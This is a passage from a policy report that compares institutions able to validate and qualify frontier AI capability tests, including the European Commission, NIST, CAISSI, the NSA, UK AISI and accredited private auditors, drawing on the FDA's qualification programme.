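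**Incident records** are the evidence closest to real harm. Aguirre and colleagues call for a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. This database would be most useful for release advice, because the model usually goes on sale and the institute can compare its warnings with what happens. But a lack of recorded incidents proves little, because the safeguards may have worked or the victims may not have noticed that the attackers used AI.

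Records can't show whether a refusal was right, because a blocked model causes no incidents whether or not it was dangerous. The authority would therefore eventually learn about some of its misses but hardly ever about its false alarms. It could check a refusal by watching what happens when a freely downloadable model reaches the same score, which might take about eight months, judging by CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag. If serious attacks didn't increase then, the block was probably a mistake, unless defenders had used those months to prepare.

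## Who could act as the qualifying authority

No public body qualifies evaluations of frontier AI models today. A body that took on this work would have to examine the evidence behind tests like the 200-task cyber test, publish how often each test is wrong, and withdraw it once models became too capable for it. Decision-makers would also have to accept the results, and most of the candidate bodies cannot require them to.

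### What the role needs

The FDA's programme suggests six requirements.

- *A legal mandate.* Section 507 orders the US health secretary, who acts through the FDA, to run a qualification process. An agency without such an order can drop the work when its leadership changes, which makes it risky for anyone to pay for years of validation.
- *Technical skill.* Staff must be able to notice, for example, that a strong reasoning model scored badly because it ran out of tokens. They can get help with this. The U.S. Code allows the FDA to consult research consortia about submissions, and requires it to disclose whether outside scientists took part.
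- *Access.* The authority has to run unreleased models, sometimes without their safeguards, and read test items that may be hazardous or secret.
- *Independence.* Neither a developer nor an elected official should be able to change a finding that they dislike.
- *A duty to answer.* Anyone who submits a test should get a reasoned reply by a known date.
- *A power to withdraw.* The authority must be able to end a test's status even if its creator objects.

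The FDA itself is weakest on the duty to answer. The law makes it accept or decline each submission but sets no deadlines, leaving those to guidance. An AI authority would need to be faster, and that takes people. Suppose it keeps eight tests current, reviews each one every six months, and assigns four people to each review for three months. It then needs

$$8 \times 2 \times 4 \times \frac{3}{12} = 16$$

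full-time reviewers before it looks at a single new application. That is nearly half the 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot of tests inside cryptographically secure environments. "Double-blind" presumably means that the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model's weights. This arrangement may make access easier for whoever runs a qualified test, but the qualifying authority would still have to read the questions to judge whether a test measures, for example, skill in virology.

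An authority that held many companies' secrets would also attract spies. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about Executive Order 14409, which could concentrate sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems.

### Why the FDA's word carries weight

The FDA both qualifies tools and decides on the drug applications that rely on them. When it qualifies a blood test, it makes a promise about how it will treat that test in later applications, and it has the power to keep that promise. If a university declared the same test suitable, the drug company would still have to persuade the FDA.

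Car safety in the United States works similarly. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Because the regulator runs the tests itself, carmakers know it will take them seriously.

The best authority to qualify an AI evaluation depends on the regulatory decision the evaluation will support. A body that makes no decisions about models can publish an excellent opinion on a test, but another body has to adopt that opinion.

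| Candidate | Relevant decision it makes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Designates models and can request mitigation | Few staff, no duty to answer applications |
| European standards bodies | None | Slow, with no access to models |
| NIST and CAISSI | None | Cannot commit anyone to accepting a test |
| National Security Agency | Designates covered frontier models | No public evidence or outside check |
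| UK AISI | None | Cannot commit anyone to accepting a test |
| New York's new AI office | Sets reporting rules | Unproven skill, possible federal override |
| Federally funded research centres | None | Dependence on a sponsoring agency |
| Private evaluators or an industry body | None, except where developers decide about their own models | Developers' money or control |
| International network of institutes | None | No power over its members |

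### The European bodies

The Commission comes closest to the FDA's position because it could commit to relying on a particular test when designating models or requesting mitigation measures, and could honour that commitment. Its AI Office can demand access to a model, including the weights. The Joint Research Centre has published the studies on capability benchmarks and compute thresholds, and the AI Act gives the scientific panel the task of helping to develop evaluation methods. It would be sensible for the research centre to examine the evidence and the panel to publish an opinion before the AI Office decides.

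The Act does not require the Commission to answer requests to qualify a test, so the AI Office could ignore the creator of a good benchmark. The Commission could set up a procedure through guidelines, but it could also later withdraw them. So far it has put more effort into criteria for external evaluators than into criteria for tests.

The Commission is also a political body that wants a strong European AI industry and has to deal with governments that dislike its rules. This is the main reason to publish the panel's opinion first. The Commission could still overrule its experts, but everyone would see that it had.

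The European standards bodies would be a poor choice for qualifying individual tests. Their committees of national delegates, many from companies, take several years to write a standard by consensus, but a cyber test can go out of date in a few months. A standard on how to validate a test would stay current much longer, and the Commission could judge applications against it. The presumption of conformity would give providers a reason to use the tests that passed.

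### Guidance from NIST, and what a ruling would add

NIST has plenty of expertise in measurement but makes no regulatory decisions about frontier models. Most of its work on AI evaluation is voluntary guidance.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft the agency opened for comment in January 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, and it covers choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. A team that followed it would probably run the cyber test well and report the score honestly. But the team would still need a qualifying authority to decide whether a score of 54% is low enough for a developer to leave out a safeguard, because that depends on what happens if the test is wrong.

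NIST's August draft, AI 200-2, is even further from qualification. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Such an assessment may well be best for a hospital choosing software to summarise patient records, but two regulators who want to compare findings on the same model need the same test.

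NIST's blind-data programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), has more of what a qualified test would need. According to NIST's July road map (NIST 2026), data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can see, and model providers submit models. NIST acts as a neutral host, runs the models on the hidden data, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. This arrangement resembles the FDA's heart-rhythm database.

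The programme is still very small. It started with results from one model and three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. None measures a dangerous capability. NIST plans to make the system secure enough for sensitive but unclassified information, which would exclude the NSA's tasks and perhaps the most hazardous biology questions. Models are tested in the order they are submitted, which could be a problem for a developer two weeks from a release.

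A bigger difference is that NIST claims less for its tests than qualification would require. NIST's *FAQs* state that performance on the programme's tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and that the agency does not approve or endorse any product. The policy on products would not prevent qualification, since approving a test is different from approving a model. The warning about new data and tasks is more of an obstacle, because a qualified test is useful only if its score indicates something about what the model would do elsewhere, and someone has to be prepared to say so and defend it.

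CAISSI has moved a little closer to endorsing particular tests. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI that aims to help government agencies determine the risk of AI models. If CAISSI stated which agency should use DualChem, for which decision and at what score, it would have written most of a context of use. It would still need evidence that the score has predictive value and an agency willing to act on the score.

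### Putting the American centre into law

CAISSI has no statute of its own. Successive administrations have renamed it and changed its priorities, and in 2026 the White House removed one director and reportedly asked staff to answer informally to a White House office. It therefore could not credibly promise a company that a test would still count in two years.

On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the most that the centre could receive in 2026. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and offered two amendments, one raising it to $100 million and the other removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts"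 the centre could hire. He withdrew both because the right figures were not yet clear. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

A statute would make the centre more permanent, and lifting the cap on experts would matter as much as the money. But an authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the funds each year. Roll Call's account also doesn't mention any power to qualify a test or any official who would have to accept one.

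The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte also sponsors, could supply that part. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the centre, would publish test methods and apply them, much as the FDA does. This arrangement would be good in principle, but the Secretary is a political appointee, so the bill should let the centre publish its scientific findings without the Secretary's approval.

### The British institute and the international network

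UK AISI has much more money than its American counterpart and a strong record of finding vulnerabilities, and it also works on methods. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute published technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. The institute could examine the evidence for a test well. But it cannot block a release, and its access to models depends on developers' consent, which Anthropic reportedly withheld for Mythos 5.1. Its approval would therefore matter only where another body chose to adopt it.

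The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice* advises third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests to decide why they are testing, define what they want to measure, and check that the benchmark measures it. When a program or another AI model does the scoring, it advises them to compare a sample of the scores with human judgements.

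The document excludes building new tests and interpreting results. It also excludes agentic tests, safeguard tests and human uplift studies. It therefore does not cover the cyber, hijacking and safeguard tests in the context-of-use statements above, or the laboratory trial that would anchor the biology test.

Even within its scope, guidance can leave open a choice that a ruling must settle. The network reasonably recommends scoring every model in the same way but letting evaluators adapt the prompts to each model when they want its best performance. If the Commission and a developer adapt the prompts differently, they may get scores on opposite sides of a threshold even though both followed the guidance. A qualified test would have to fix the prompts, or at least how long each side may spend improving them.

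The network would also find it hard to stay out of politics. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American centre aims for practices that "reflect American values" and will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members presumably have their own interests. They could still agree on statistics, but they would find it much harder to rule jointly that a particular company's model had crossed a threshold.

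### States and private bodies

New York's new office could collect comparable scores from every large developer, which would be useful evidence for qualifying a test. But the state's attorney general enforces the law in court, so the office could not promise that a court would treat a test as decisive. Congress might also remove the office's powers. According to Roll Call, the draft framework that became the FRONTIER Act would override many state AI laws.

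Private evaluators have much of the skill a qualifying authority would need. METR and Apollo Research already work inside leading companies, and they can hire specialists faster than most governments. But they depend on developers for access and often for money. Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. DualChem may be an excellent benchmark, but a body that qualified tests could hardly be owned in large part by a company whose models would be tested.

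An industry body would have the same problem to a greater degree. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could help its members agree on a common test, which they could then use for their own thresholds. Other people would have little reason to trust thresholds that the companies had set for themselves. Members might still be willing to pool validation data, which would help.

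### Setting the standard and applying it

The National Security Agency makes a decision, and the result of its own test is meant to determine it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency would both set the standards and verify that they are met, with nobody outside who has the expertise to catch errors. The order's text partly supports this objection. NIST's director has a consulting role while the agencies build the scheme, but is not among the officials whom the NSA's director must consult on the determination.

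Yet the FDA also holds both roles, deciding which tools qualify and then using their results to judge drugs. Several features of its programme keep this tolerable.

The FDA usually judges tools that outsiders have built. The pathology dataset would have been an exception, because FDA scientists led the project. The NSA, by contrast, helps write its benchmark, sets the threshold and applies it.

The FDA's evidence is also public, and the agency must update the record at least twice a year, so critics can check it for mistakes. American officials have been far less open about the framework for covered models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

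Drug companies can rely on an unqualified tool instead of a qualified one, and they can challenge the refusal of a drug at a hearing and then in court. An AI developer that disagrees with the NSA has no alternative test to offer and no right of appeal.

The people at the FDA who qualify a tool are also somewhat separate from those who review a particular drug. Companies complain that reviewers sometimes ask for more justification even after a tool is qualified. This is a real burden, but it comes partly from a useful check, since reviewers are free to raise problems they find with a tool.

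The determination could therefore stay with the NSA, with the missing checks added. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement, in which the Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors check a service's security and officials decide whether to authorise it.

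The proposal names four candidates: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and suitable staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money and are more independent of industry than most private evaluators.

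They have less independence from the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors these centres, and it directly sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that a benchmark was poor. The agencies could reduce the problem by choosing a centre with a different sponsor, fixing its funding for several years and letting it publish an unclassified summary of its findings.

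A centre could examine either every model or each edition of the benchmark. The federation acknowledges that an extra step between developers and the agencies takes time. Examining every model could use up much of the 30-day access period, whereas a review of the benchmark could be finished before any model arrived and would serve every developer. Reviewing the benchmark is also closer to qualification and probably the better use of scarce experts.

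Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a research centre for the Commerce Department. The paper favours such a centre because it would combine independent analysis with a lasting tie to a government agency. The laboratory would strengthen the department's expertise and would not answer to the NSA. But it would also support export promotion and trade negotiations, and helping to sell American AI abroad would make it less suited to judging whether that AI is dangerous. It would therefore need a separate unit for qualifying tests.

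### One authority, mutual recognition or accreditation

A single authority would be simplest for developers, who could submit one file and get one answer. It would also concentrate scarce experts in one place. But no existing body has power over both the European and the American decisions, and a new one would probably need a treaty. A single authority would also expose every decision that relied on a test to the same mistakes and political pressure.

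Countries could instead recognise each other's work. Drug regulators have some experience of this. In 2008 the FDA and its European counterpart considered the same application for seven biomarkers of kidney damage in animal studies, and both accepted them. Each agency made its own decision, but the applicants had to assemble the evidence only once.

AI regulators should probably share evidence in the same way but reach their own verdicts, because a test that is good enough for classifying a model in Brussels can be far from good enough for blocking one in Washington. Suppose checking a test's validation data takes 12 staff-months, and deciding whether the test suits a particular decision takes another 3. Three authorities that each did everything would need $3 \times (12 + 3) = 45$ staff-months. If they shared the first part, they would need $12 + 3 \times 3 = 21$.

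Sharing works only if the authorities trust each other's laboratories. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, which NIST lists among its evaluation news, is a useful start because the British and American institutes had to agree on methods and conclusions. If the institutes ran the same test separately and compared scores, they would learn more about how far they can rely on each other. Secret tasks are harder to share. The NSA is unlikely to give its tasks to the Commission, so the two might be able to exchange only summaries.

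Accrediting private bodies would add people to run the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and several universities, gives the fullest proposal. It describes audits that check a company's safety claims against non-public information, with four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best of current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a separate non-profit body would oversee them. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

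Some contributors work for organisations that would presumably seek accreditation, so they have an interest in the market the proposal would create. But the proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from AI companies, and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable result.

The rule against shopping matters even if every auditor is honest. Take a model with a true rate of 62% on the cyber test, and suppose that each auditor draws a fresh 200 tasks from the pool. Any one of them has about a 28% chance of measuring less than 60%. If the company hires five and shows the regulator only the lowest score, the chance that this score is below the cut-off is

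$$1 - 0.72^5 \approx 0.81.$$

An authority could prevent this by requiring companies to register each test before running it and to report every score.

Accreditation cannot replace qualification because it covers the testers, not the test. The two might also conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own metrics and criteria so that they don't just check what a company has chosen, whereas qualification fixes the metric in advance. Auditors could handle this by running the qualified test exactly as written for the decision it serves and investigating everything else as they see fit.

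The most workable arrangement is probably for each decision-maker to qualify tests for its own decisions, using a shared evidence file and accredited evaluators. The Commission could begin under its existing powers, while the Commerce Department would need something like the FRONTIER Act. Withdrawing a qualification would need the most coordination. If British testers discovered that the cyber tasks had leaked into training data, every authority relying on those tasks would have to know within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop being true. Authorities sharing an evidence file could apply the same rule to tests, suspending the affected edition everywhere until each authority decided whether to reinstate it.
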